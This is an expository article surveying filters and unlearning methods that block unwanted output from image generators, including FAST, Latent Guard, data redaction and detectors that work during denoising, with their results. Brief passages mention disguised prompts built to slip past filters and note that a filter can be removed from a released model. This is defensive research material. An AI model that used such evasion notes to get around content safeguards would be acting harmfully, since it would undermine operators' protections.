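Panda and AP also try augmentation in the latent space by fitting a normal distribution to each group of marked vectors and sampling 5,000 artificial vectors from it. This hardly changes the difference of means, because the average of the artificial vectors is close to the average of the originals. It also makes little difference to the support vector machine on bangs, but on digit 5 it lowers the AUC from 0.69 to 0.57 with the GAN's own vectors and from 0.83 to 0.70 with the inverter's. Sampling adds no new information, because twenty vectors vary in at most 19 independent directions and the artificial vectors vary only in those same directions.

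### Marking only the unwanted images

Users may be willing to report bad images but not label good ones. For this case, Panda and AP search for acceptable examples automatically. They average the latent vectors of the 20 unwanted images and score each of the 20 against that average. Then they sample new random vectors and keep those whose scores are far below the lowest of the original 20. These vectors serve as the acceptable group, and the rest of the method stays the same.

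When the user marked only one kind of image, the filter detected 98% of bangs using the GAN's own vectors and the difference of means, compared with 91% when the user marked both kinds. For digit 5, the rate was 72% instead of 69%. Panda and AP find it remarkable that the filter detects more with less feedback.

For bangs, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, so the filter had not become better at telling the faces apart. More likely, its threshold had dropped. The search picks vectors that are as unlike the unwanted ones as possible. These score much lower than typical harmless vectors, which lowers the midpoint used as the threshold. In the earlier example, suppose the search replaced the acceptable average (−1, −2) with (−5, −5). The reference vector becomes (8, 6), which points in the same direction as before, but the acceptable average now scores −7 and the threshold falls from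 0.5 to −2. The vector (0, 0.5), which passed before with a score of 0.3, is now well above the threshold. A lower threshold makes the filter catch more unwanted images but also block more harmless ones.

The inverter versions did worse on digits without acceptable examples. With the support vector machine, the detection rate for digit 5 fell from 55% to 39%.

### When features come in bundles

Panda and AP name entanglement as the main limitation of their method. Two features are entangled when their directions in the latent space are not at right angles, so moving along one also changes the other. They give the example of beards, which in CelebA-HQ go together with moustaches and being male. A filter against beards may therefore also block men who have only a moustache, or no facial hair at all.

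Shen and colleagues measured this effect in their face GAN. The directions for pose and smile were nearly at right angles to all the others, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.04. But the cosine was 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, 0.49 between age and gender, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. They attribute the overlap partly to correlations in the training photographs.

Suppose an operator of that GAN wants to block eyeglasses. Moving a latent vector 2 units in the male direction raises its eyeglasses score by 2 × 0.52 = 1.04. The scores of random vectors have a standard deviation of 1, so this increase can push many images of men without glasses over a threshold.

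For editing, Shen and colleagues solve the problem by subtracting the shared part. With n₁ for eyeglasses and n₂ for gender, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

which is at right angles to n₂. Moving a face along it adds glasses and leaves gender roughly alone. A filter could use the same correction, though FAST does not include it and an operator would need a second set of marked images to find n₂. It also has a cost. The corrected direction differs from the original by about 31 degrees, so if both boundaries pass through the origin, the two filters would disagree about roughly 17% of random faces. If the original direction was the best guide to glasses, many of those changes would be new mistakes. The operator gives up some accuracy for a score that no longer depends on the gender direction.

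The correction fails in StyleGAN's W space. Shen and colleagues found that StyleGAN can learn an age direction that already includes eyeglasses but is almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. Subtracting the shared part then removes almost nothing, so the older faces still get glasses. A cosine near zero therefore does not prove that two features are independent, and someone checking a filter would have to look at the faces it blocks.

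A small sample also introduces chance correlations. For example, if half of all faces smile, whether or not they wear hats, the share of smiling faces will differ between two groups of 20 by chance, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Among dozens of such unrelated features, a few will differ by 30 points or more, and the reference vector will include them as if they were part of the hat. Marking more images reduces this error, but not the entanglement that the GAN has learned.

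Panda and AP plan to look for inverters whose latent space separates features more cleanly. They also want to extend FAST to diffusion models, but they expect it to need changes because the starting noise may not encode the unwanted feature. In a text-to-image model, the same noise can become a beach or a courtroom, depending on the prompt, so the average starting noise of unwanted pictures would contain little information about the unwanted feature. Averaging could still work on another vector, such as an embedding of the finished picture.

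### Is filtering a kind of unlearning?

Panda and AP present FAST as a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) distinguish a strong and a weak definition. The strong definition requires the model's parameters to follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained without the data, while the weak one requires this only of the outputs. Baumhauer and colleagues developed the weak definition for classifiers, and Panda and AP apply it to GANs.

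Their theorem compares four distributions over images:

- P_A is the target, the distribution of acceptable images.
- P_R is the output of a GAN retrained without the unwanted images.
- P_U is the output of a GAN whose weights an unlearning method has edited.
- P_F is the output of the original GAN with a filter.

The theorem measures the distance between two distributions, P and Q, as the largest value of |ln P(O) − ln Q(O)| over all sets O of images. Here P(O) is the probability that an image drawn from P belongs to O. If the distance is 0.1, P(O) and Q(O) differ by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11, for every set O.

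The theorem assumes that P_R is within a distance ε₁ of P_A, that P_F is within ε₂ of P_A, and that P_U is within ε of P_R. The proof then goes from P_F to P_U by way of the other two. By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

|ln P_F(O) − ln P_U(O)| ≤ |ln P_F(O) − ln P_A(O)| + |ln P_A(O) − ln P_R(O)| + |ln P_R(O) − ln P_U(O)|

The three terms on the right are at most ε₂, ε₁ and ε, so the filtered GAN and the unlearned GAN differ by at most ε + ε₁ + ε₂. With ε = 0.1 and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.05, this bound is 0.2, so the filtered GAN would produce any set of acceptable images between 0.82 and 1.22 times as often as the unlearned one.

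The proof is sound, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If two models are both close to the same target, they are close to each other. A user needs to know whether a particular filter is close to the target, and the theorem assumes that it is. Panda and AP describe filtering and weak unlearning as equivalent for black-box models, which is more than this argument establishes.

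FAST probably doesn't meet the assumption. It blocks every latent vector above its threshold, and the accuracy figures show that many of the blocked vectors produce harmless images. Unless the GAN can also produce the same images from vectors below the threshold, their probability is positive under P_A but zero under P_F. The distance between the two distributions is then infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the bound is uninformative.

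The theorem also covers only sets of acceptable images. One of these is the set of all acceptable images, so the theorem does limit the total amount of unwanted output. With ε₂ = 0.05, at least e^−0.05 (about 95.1%) of the output must be acceptable, so at most 4.9% can be unwanted. But this limit comes from the assumption about ε₂. The theorem does not show how to build a filter that achieves it, or which unwanted images would remain.

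The largest omission comes from the weak definition itself, which compares only outputs, so the GAN can keep its full ability to generate unwanted images. Baumhauer and colleagues describe how a company could abuse this by training a new model without the data it is supposed to delete, storing it with the old model, and always answering with the new one. The outputs would satisfy the weak definition, although the company has deleted nothing. Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that the definition only makes sense for people who act in good faith. FAST similarly leaves the original generator in place, so anyone who runs it without the filter can generate the unwanted images again.

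Their own filter for classifiers is a linear operation on the classifier's outputs, so they can merge it into the network's last layer and delete the original version of that layer. To test how closely the result resembled real retraining, they trained 100 image classifiers with pictures of aeroplanes and 100 without, then removed the aeroplane class from the first group. They used another classifier to predict from a model's outputs which group it came from. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means always right, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.61 when they had only cut off the aeroplane output, and 0.15 when they had used the filter. Panda and AP ran no such test against a retrained GAN.

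### Editing the weights instead

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, object to filters because a developer who hands a model to someone else cannot control whether that person uses the filter. A filter also takes memory and time after every generation. Their alternative, data redaction, changes the GAN's weights so that it stops producing the unwanted images.

To stop a GAN from producing unwanted images, Kong and Chaudhuri resume its training with one change. The discriminator also receives unwanted images and learns to classify them as fake, so producing them no longer lowers the generator's loss. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that, in the ideal case, the generator learns the original data distribution minus the unwanted region.

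They also show that retraining without the unwanted data may not be enough. Suppose a model can only learn bell curves, and the data follow a standard normal distribution. To avoid values below −1.5 or above 1.5, someone deletes them from the data and fits a new curve to the rest. The new curve is narrower, but with plenty of data, about 4% of its output would still fall in the forbidden region, compared with 13% before. The theorem about filtering uses the retrained model as the standard that an unlearned model has to match, but a good filter could do better by blocking the unwanted output completely.

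In their experiments, redaction worked well on small images. A GAN trained on MNIST for 200 rounds produced zeros 11% of the time. After 8 more rounds, the share fell below 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, redaction cut the share of aeroplanes from 13% to about 1%. Retraining after deleting aeroplanes and similar pictures only reduced the share to 6.2%.

These results look much stronger than FAST's 69% detection of the digit 5, but Kong and Chaudhuri used the weights and the full training set, while FAST used 40 marked images and had access to neither. Kong and Chaudhuri also used a label classifier to count the unwanted images and, in one version of their method, to guide the training. A generator trained against a classifier may learn to produce unwanted images that the classifier mislabels. Kong and Chaudhuri point out that a variant of their method, in which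 the discriminator stays fixed, could be used to do this deliberately.

The same researchers later extended redaction to models that take a text prompt or a chosen voice as input. UC San Diego's *Fighting AI Fire with ML Firepower* calls this 2024 study small in scale and reports that the edited model, when given a blocked voice, speaks in a generic one.

A filter like Stable Diffusion's checker may be enough for an operator who runs the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, a copy may lack the filter, but it will include any edit to the weights. Even such an edit may not remove the unwanted knowledge. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) found that classifiers that seem to have forgotten a class can still encode it in their inner layers, with only the final layer suppressing it. *ESC Erasing Space Concept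 for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) similarly reports that existing unlearning methods can leave the knowledge in a model's features. An edit that only suppresses knowledge works much like a filter inside the network, though it is harder to remove than a separate filter.

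## Can a prompt be checked before anything is generated?

FAST's GANs take no text, so there was no prompt to check. Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, checks prompts for text-to-image models by comparing each one with a list of unwanted concepts.

### Why plain similarity gets lost in the prompt

The simplest check embeds the prompt and each listed concept with CLIP's text encoder and blocks the prompt if its cosine similarity to any concept is high. Because both inputs are text, the modality gap between images and text does not arise. Yet in Liu and colleagues' tests, this method reached an AUC of only 0.697, even when the prompt explicitly named the concept.

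The embedding represents the whole prompt, so mentioning other things can lower its similarity to the unwanted concept. Suppose the embedding is the sum of perpendicular unit vectors, one for each thing the prompt mentions. A prompt that mentions the unwanted concept and three other things has a cosine similarity of 1/√4 = 0.5 with the concept. With fifteen other things, the similarity falls to 1/√16 = 0.25. A short harmless prompt on a related subject might score 0.4, so any threshold low enough to block the long prompt would also block the short one.

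Shared subject matter makes this worse. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) describes how a language model's safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic, so the averages of the two groups point in almost the same direction. Unsafe answers can score higher than safe ones on similarity to the safe average.

Plain CLIP similarity had a similar problem on I2P++, which combines unwanted prompts from an image-prompt website with harmless photo captions. Its AUC was 0.299, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the captions usually scored as more similar to the unwanted concepts than the unwanted prompts did. Dilution could explain this if the website's prompts mention more things, such as artists and styles, than the captions do.

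### Weighting the words for each concept

A text encoder produces a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Latent Guard keeps these vectors separate and passes them through a small trained layer. The encoder's weights do not change, so the image generator works as before.

Write Z_p for the prompt's token vectors and Z_c for the concept's, with one row per token. The layer uses cross-attention to decide how much each word of the prompt matters for that concept:

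Q = Z_c W_Q, K = Z_p W_K, V = Z_p W_V

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

h_p = linear(A V), h_c = linear(Z_c)

The W matrices hold learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors in Q, K and V. Each entry of Q Kᵀ scores one word of the prompt against one word of the concept. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and A V is the weighted average of the prompt's word vectors. "Linear" denotes two more learned layers, one for the prompt and one for the concept. The final design runs 16 copies of the attention step in parallel, with d = 128, and combines their results. It has 1.3 million trained parameters, compared with 63 million in the encoder.

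Because Q comes from the concept, the same prompt gets a different embedding h_p for each concept on the list. The filter blocks the prompt if

1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

for at least one concept c. This is the same as requiring a cosine above 1 − γ. All concepts share one γ, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker has a separate threshold for each.

Suppose the filter receives the prompt "a man gets murdered", where the vector for "murdered" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for each of the other three words is (0, 1, 0). The concept "murder" is (1, 0, 0) and "nudity" is (0, 0, 1). This example leaves out the final linear layers. If "murdered" scores 2 against "murder" and the other words score 0, the softmax gives "murdered" a weight of 0.71 and each other word about 0.10.

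| Prompt | Concept | Weights | Weighted average | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man gets murdered | murder | 0.71 on "murdered" | (0.71, 0.29, 0) | 0.93 |
| a man gets murdered | nudity | equal | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0 |
| a man gets kissed | murder | equal | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

With γ = 0.3, the filter blocks cosines above 0.7, so it blocks the first prompt because of "murder" and passes the second. With equal weights, the first prompt's cosine with "murder" would have been 0.32, and the filter would have passed it.

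### Training on near-identical pairs

The layer learns these weights from groups of three: a concept, an unwanted prompt that contains it, and a harmless prompt that is otherwise similar. "Murder", "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" form one such group. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

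loss = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the concept and its own unwanted prompt. The sum covers the cosines s⁻ between the concept and every other prompt in the batch, including the harmless counterpart. With a batch of 64 groups, the loss pushes each concept away from 127 prompts. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest of these prompts.

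With τ = 0.1 and only one prompt to avoid, the loss is 0.31 if "murder" has a cosine of 0.6 with its own prompt and 0.5 with the kissing prompt. Lowering the second cosine to 0.2 cuts the loss to 0.02. The two prompts share "a man gets", so the layer can separate them only by the last word.

Liu and colleagues never put the same concept into a batch twice, because training would then push a prompt away from its own concept. But a batch can still contain near-synonyms, such as "murder" and "killing". The loss then pushes the murder prompt away from "killing", which an operator wouldn't want.

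Training took 1,000 steps, or about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. That is roughly two passes through the training data.

### The CoPro dataset

No public dataset paired unwanted prompts with concepts, so Liu and colleagues built one, called CoPro (Concepts and Prompts), with the open language model Mixtral 8x7B. It covers 723 concepts and contains 226,104 prompts, made up of 56,526 prompts in four versions each: one that names the concept, one that uses a synonym, one that an automated attack has disguised, and a harmless rewrite. They trained the layer only on the explicit prompts and their harmless rewrites for 578 of the concepts, and used the other 145 concepts for testing.

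The rewritten sentences differ from the originals in mood as well as in the concept, because the instructions to Mixtral asked for a very positive version of each sentence. In one published example, marks of strangulation around a neck become a necklace of flowers. The layer may therefore partly learn to recognise cheerful sentences. CoPro's own tests cannot reveal this, because their harmless prompts come from the same process.

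Harmless and unwanted prompts formed separate groups in the learned space. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who had trained the layer only to match concepts with prompts, but some separation is to be expected because the loss pushes every harmless prompt away from every concept in its batch.

Liu and colleagues released CoPro in July 2024, and later papers have used it beyond the comparison it was built for. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses 10,000 prompts from CoPro to test a different safety method across seven categories, from harassment to violence. *SPOT* (2026) draws on CoProV2, a version that pairs prompts with images.

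### Results from 2024

The table gives AUCs on CoPro for the full system, two reduced versions of it, and two methods that use existing encoders without further training. BERTScore is a similarity measure based on the text encoder BERT. "New" marks the 145 concepts absent from the layer's training data.

| Method | Explicit | Synonym | Disguised | New, explicit | New, synonym | New, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
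| Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| Without harmless prompts in training | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| BERTScore | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 | 0.832 | 0.622 | 0.556 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.596 | 0.560 |

Latent Guard benefits more from the harmless prompts in its training data than from cross-attention. Without those prompts, it is barely better than plain CLIP similarity on synonyms. Cross-attention mainly helps with disguised prompts. On explicit prompts and synonyms, a simpler layer without it, trained on the same data, nearly matches the full system, so a layer can learn to ignore most irrelevant words through training alone.

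Latent Guard's results on disguised prompts make sense because such a prompt must still convey its meaning to the generator's text encoder, which the filter also uses. With three other methods of disguise, the AUC was between 0.881 and 0.955. However, all of these attacks targeted CLIP, not Latent Guard itself. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can use the published weights to design prompts against the filter.

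Two simpler methods beat Latent Guard on some tests. A word list correctly classified 89.5% of explicit prompts with new concepts, compared with 86.7% for Latent Guard, but the word list was close to chance on synonyms. A language model with 7 billion parameters, asked whether each prompt was safe, correctly classified 86.7% of disguised prompts with trained concepts, compared with 82.9% for Latent Guard. Latent Guard's accuracy on explicit prompts was lower than an AUC of 0.985 would allow, probably because all six tests used the same threshold.

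Latent Guard did less well on prompts from other sources. Its AUC was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion, a smaller collection of unwanted and harmless prompts, and 0.749 on I2P++. Its accuracy on the two datasets was 79.4% and 70.1%, even after Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold for each. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training data was less accurate, at 73.7% and 65.4%, so comparing prompts with named concepts helped. Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable to Latent Guard.

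Liu and colleagues also generated pictures from the prompts that passed the filter and ran two image classifiers on those pictures. On Unsafe Diffusion, the share of pictures classified as inappropriate fell from 47.1% without any protection to 2.9% with the filter. However, each blocked prompt counted as a blank, acceptable picture, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0%.

### An editable list, and what it costs to run

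The operator can add a concept without retraining by running its name through the encoder and the trained layer once and storing the result. This is the design's main advantage, and the table shows that AUCs for new concepts are close to those for trained ones. The filter can also name the concept it found. In a separate test, the nearest concept was the right one for about 93% of unwanted prompts.

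This evidence covers only new concepts that resemble the training ones, since Mixtral produced the 145 test concepts and the 578 training concepts in the same way. Liu and colleagues' example of a late addition, the name of a newly elected president, is quite different, and CoPro has no test for it. The breadth of the training list also matters, since the AUC for explicit prompts with new concepts fell from 0.944 to 0.884 when the layer trained on 75 concepts instead of 578.

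With an editable list, the operator is also responsible for any gaps. With a random half of the 578 concepts, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 79.4% to 60.0%, and with a tenth it was 54.8%. Part of this drop may occur because the filter uses the closest match on the list. A shorter list offers fewer chances of a close match, so a threshold tuned for the full list will miss more unsafe prompts. On CoPro's explicit prompts with trained concepts, accuracy was still 81.0% with a tenth of the list.

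Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of graphics memory. With up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest setting took about 35 milliseconds. The language model took 383 milliseconds per prompt, and Stable Diffusion takes seconds to make a picture. These figures leave out the text encoding, which the generator has to do anyway. An operator who switches to a generator with a different encoder must retrain the layer, because it learns from the encoder it runs on.

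### Prompt checks since Latent Guard

Later systems also make a small addition to a frozen text encoder, but many change what they compare the prompt with. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a user can keep adjusting a prompt until its similarity to a single concept falls below the threshold. Their system instead uses a trained layer to find the prompt's nearest neighbours among stored unwanted prompts and among stored harmless ones. A second small network then uses both sets of similarities to decide whether the prompt is unwanted. If the prompt looks unwanted, the system still generates the picture but blurs the regions that match. Users get no clear refusal to help them adjust their wording, but the operator no longer saves the computation needed to generate the picture.

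*PurifyGen* (2025) needs no training. It compares each token with a list of unwanted concepts and a list of clean ones, and treats the token as risky if it is at least as close to the unwanted list as to the clean one. An operator can edit both lists, whereas *SafeGuider* uses a trained classifier, which has no list to edit.

HyPE, by contrast, models only harmless prompts. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it places prompts in hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to hierarchies, and flags any prompt whose distance from the centre exceeds a radius R. R is the detector's only trained parameter and is learned from harmless prompts. But the underlying encoder had already been trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the system as a whole still depends on unwanted data. HyPE passed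 99% of harmless photo captions but caught only 66% of the unwanted prompts in a version of I2P. Operators can't set it to allow one subject and block another.

Another extension, Latent Guard++, sends prompts to a language model when Latent Guard's result is uncertain. This is sensible because the language model had better results on disguised prompts, but the only evidence that the combination works is weak, since it comes from *ANLP Project*, an undated student project.

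### What the prompt does not reveal

A prompt check examines the text without the image it will produce. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses a test set of 50 short, harmlessly worded prompts that reliably lead image models to produce nudity. The generator has learned to associate the words with nudity, but the words themselves don't match anything on a list of unwanted concepts.

A prompt labeled unwanted can also produce an acceptable picture. When Liu and colleagues generated pictures from 8,172 of CoPro's explicit unwanted prompts, the two image classifiers flagged only 23.2% of the pictures. The classifiers may have missed some, since they were not made for synthetic images. But CoPro labels a prompt by the concept it contains, and one prompt for "alcoholic" merely describes a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. A filter that detects the concept perfectly would block that picture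 too.

When a model accepts a picture along with the text, checking only the text can also miss an unwanted picture. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Latent Guard's design to video generators that take both. It merges the embeddings of the picture and the prompt, then uses each concept to weight the result, and is also trained on safe counterparts. When the picture was unwanted and the text harmless, CLIP similarity on the text alone was 50.0% accurate, the same as guessing. Latent Guard with a separate image check reached 77.3%, and ConceptGuard 94.4%. When the text itself was unwanted and explicit, Latent Guard with the image check was slightly more accurate than ConceptGuard, at 99.7%.

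Liu and colleagues recommend combining Latent Guard with other safeguards. A word list, which takes little compute, would check the prompt first, followed by Latent Guard to catch rephrased requests. The generator would then steer away from unwanted content during denoising, and a filter would check the finished picture.

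## Can unwanted content be detected while an image is forming?

Whether a picture is unsafe depends on the seed as well as the prompt. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten pictures from each of 7,640 prompts on unsafe subjects, changing only the seed. For 90% of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was unsafe, but only 54% of all the pictures were. A check during generation could catch such differences before the picture is finished.

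### What exists before the picture does

Partway through denoising, the latent (the grid of numbers that the model will later decode into a picture) is a mixture:

z = a z₀ + b ε

Here z₀ is the finished latent and ε is random noise. At the start a is close to 0 and b close to 1, and by the end they have swapped. At each step the network predicts the noise. Subtracting the whole prediction ê at once gives an early estimate of the finished latent:

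ẑ₀ = (z − b ê) / a

Suppose z₀ = 2, ε = 1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, so z = 2.0. If the network predicts ε as 0.9 instead of 1, the estimate of z₀ is (2.0 − 0.72) / 0.6 = 2.13, which is close to the true value of 2. Much earlier in the process, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.995, the same error would shift the estimate by about 1, which is why early estimates are blurry.

The network's layers also compute activations, the intermediate numbers that lead to the prediction. A detector can read these too.

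A forming image looks like static at first, but it already carries information. When Liu, Zhang and Long started one image with a violent prompt and switched to an unrelated, harmless prompt after the first step, the finished image still contained blood.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most of the methods below depend on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) to make images follow their prompts more closely. Earlier systems needed a separate image classifier for this. Ho and Salimans instead trained one model to work both with and without a prompt by randomly leaving out the prompt.

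At each step, the generator runs the network twice on the same latent. Write e₀ for the predicted noise without the prompt and e_p for the prediction with it. The generator then uses

e = e₀ + s (e_p − e₀)

The difference e_p − e₀ is what the prompt contributes, and the scale s multiplies it. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the result is e_p. At a common value of s = 7.5, an entry predicted as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Lu explains that a higher scale brings pictures closer to the prompt but makes them less varied.

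A detector can read the results of both runs at almost no extra cost.

### How CSTI reads the difference

Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, compares the activations of the runs with and without the prompt instead of their final predictions. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it takes activations from one layer near the middle of the network and subtracts those of the run without the prompt from those of the run with it.

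The result is still large because the layer has many channels, each with one number for every position in the picture. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers, the mean and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). A channel with the values 3, −3, 3, −3 has a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 3, while a channel with 3, 3, 3, 3 has 3 for both. The first channel would look inactive from the mean alone, and the two channels would look the same from the root mean square alone. CSTI detected 94.5% of unwanted requests on average using both numbers, compared with 85.9% using only the mean and 82.6% using only the root mean square.

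If the layer has 1,280 channels, two numbers per channel at three steps make 7,680 numbers. CSTI rescales them and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to 128 components, the combinations along which the examples vary most. It also scales the components to equal variance. A linear readout then computes the score

score = w · v + c

where v holds the 128 components, and logistic regression sets the weights w and the constant c. Li and colleagues fitted them on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones. The reduction matters because the sample is so small. In 7,680 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 400 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit would prove nothing. In 128 dimensions it almost never can.

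The 144 unwanted examples are plain instances of the concept and include no disguised prompts. The generator stops if the score after step 15 exceeds a threshold chosen using a separate set of harmless prompts. Otherwise it continues exactly as it would without the filter.

As in any linear classifier, the weight vector w acts as a reference vector, and CSTI rejects a request when the component of v along w is large enough. The rescaling and the reduction to 128 components are also linear, so the same rule corresponds to a single reference vector in the space of the 7,680 summary numbers.

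This vector has two advantages over FAST's difference of means. First, FAST ignores the shape of the clouds of examples, while CSTI rescales the combined cloud to spread equally in every direction before fitting the boundary. Second, the two runs start from the same latent, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. CSTI also avoids Panda and AP's concern about starting noise, because it measures how the prompt changes the noise.

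The vector belongs to one generator and one concept, however. For five generators and two concepts, Li and colleagues had to fit ten detectors.

### What CSTI detects, and how early

Li and colleagues tested CSTI on three older Stable Diffusion generators (1.4, 1.5 and SDXL) and two newer transformer-based ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image. They used six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence, including some disguised prompts. At a threshold that refused 5% of harmless prompts, the average detection rate was 94.5%, ranging from 92.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95.8% on Z-Image. The rate was 96.5% for nudity and 92.5% for violence. The lowest single result was 78.4%, for one collection of disguised prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

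Much of the signal is present by step 5. Activations from that step alone gave detection rates of 88.4% for nudity and 85.2% for violence. Step 15 alone gave 92.2% overall, and including the two earlier readings adds about two percentage points. The choice of layer matters more. On SDXL, nudity detection rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer tested to 97.6% at the middle one, and on Z-Image, violence detection rose from 42.4% to 95.5%. More complex classifiers, including a small neural network, did no better on average than the linear readout.

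Stopping after step 15 cut the time per stopped request by 61% to 72%. The time fell from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds on SDXL and from 62 to 23 seconds on Z-Image. In the first section's example, where one request in a thousand is unwanted and the filter wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, early stopping would save an operator only 3% to 4% of the total computing time, nearly all of it by refusing harmless requests. The speed is a reason to prefer CSTI to an output check with the same error rates, but it doesn't justify adding a filter.

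The detection rates also count requests rather than pictures. Li and colleagues want to stop a request for unwanted content even if the generator would have failed to produce it, partly because such attempts can also spoil the picture. At step 5, CSTI may therefore be detecting mostly the prompt's meaning as the generator interprets it. This is useful against disguised prompts, but it is unclear whether CSTI could tell a safe picture from an unsafe one made from the same prompt.

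CSTI also depends on the second run of the network. Some fast generators skip classifier-free guidance to save time, and for those CSTI would need an extra run at each of its three steps.

### Reading the noise, the layers or a rough picture

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler detector, IGD, a small neural network that classifies the predicted noise at step 5 of 50. It was right 91.0% of the time on a mix of harmless and plainly worded unwanted prompts, and 93.9% of the time when the unwanted prompts were disguised, although it was trained without disguised prompts. In a plot of the data, disguised and plain prompts formed separate groups in the text encoder's space but overlapped in the space of predicted noise, which suggests why the detector worked on both. The generator has to arrive at a similar picture from either kind of prompt.

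The test has two weaknesses. All the ordinary unwanted prompts came from I2P, a collection written by users of an image website, and all the harmless ones were photo captions. IGD trained on the same two sources, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the website's prompts. That would explain why its accuracy was similar in all seven categories, from nudity to harassment (between 89% and 96%). Every I2P prompt also counted as unwanted, although Liu, Zhang and Long found that only 32% of the pictures they generated from I2P were unsafe.

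Liu, Zhang and Long built their own detector, Wukong, around labels for individual pictures. Of these systems, it is the closest to a filter with word-based reference vectors. CLIP's text encoder turns seven words, one for each category of unwanted content, into vectors that stay fixed. At step 10, Wukong uses the generator's cross-attention weights to match these words with regions of the half-formed picture. Trained layers then turn the matches into seven probabilities. Wukong's AUC was 0.95 on their own test pictures, 0.88 on I2P and 0.94 on CoPro, the dataset built for Latent Guard. It was above 0.7 even after the first step.

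Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to reach a decision, while generating and then checking a full picture takes over 10 seconds. The abstract describes its accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but the researchers did not compare the two, according to an appendix. Most of the labels came from a language model that can read images, and people checked only about a tenth of them.

Wukong and IGD need training for each generator. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead converts every generator's latents into rough pictures and gives them all to one shared classifier. The normal decoder is slow and needs a lot of memory, so FlowGuard replaces it with a linear formula, which can be fitted from as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures. A filter then removes fine detail, most of which is noise at this stage.

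The classifier has to be trained on half-formed pictures because ordinary image filters fail on them. One widely used filter flagged every picture at step 20 of 50. Yang, Fan and colleagues train the classifier on nearly finished pictures first, then on gradually noisier ones. They measure its performance with F1, which combines the share of unwanted pictures detected with the share of flagged pictures that are unwanted. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. At step 20, FlowGuard's F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 on five generators it had trained on and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. It missed about a third of the unwanted pictures on two of those four, so sharing one classifier across generators saves training but works better for some generators than others.

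*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), developed at Alibaba, combines a prompt check with a detector inside the generator. A small classifier grades the prompt as unsafe, risky or benign, using embeddings that the generator's text encoder has already computed. The system blocks unsafe prompts and alters the embeddings of risky ones. Around the middle of denoising, a second classifier examines an estimate of the finished latent, which shows recognisable content while the current latent still looks noisy. Its F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a classifier for finished images, and stopping generation at that point avoids 50% to 56% of the denoising steps.

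| Detector | What it reads | When | Its developers' main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Activations with and without the prompt | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | 94.5% detected at 5% false refusals |
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | 92.5% accuracy |
| Wukong | Features inside the network | Step 10 of 50 | AUC 0.88 to 0.95 |
| FlowGuard | Rough decoded picture | Step 20 of 50 | F1 0.74 to 0.90 |
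| InGuard's second classifier | Estimate of the finished latent | About halfway | F1 within 1.7 points of an image classifier |

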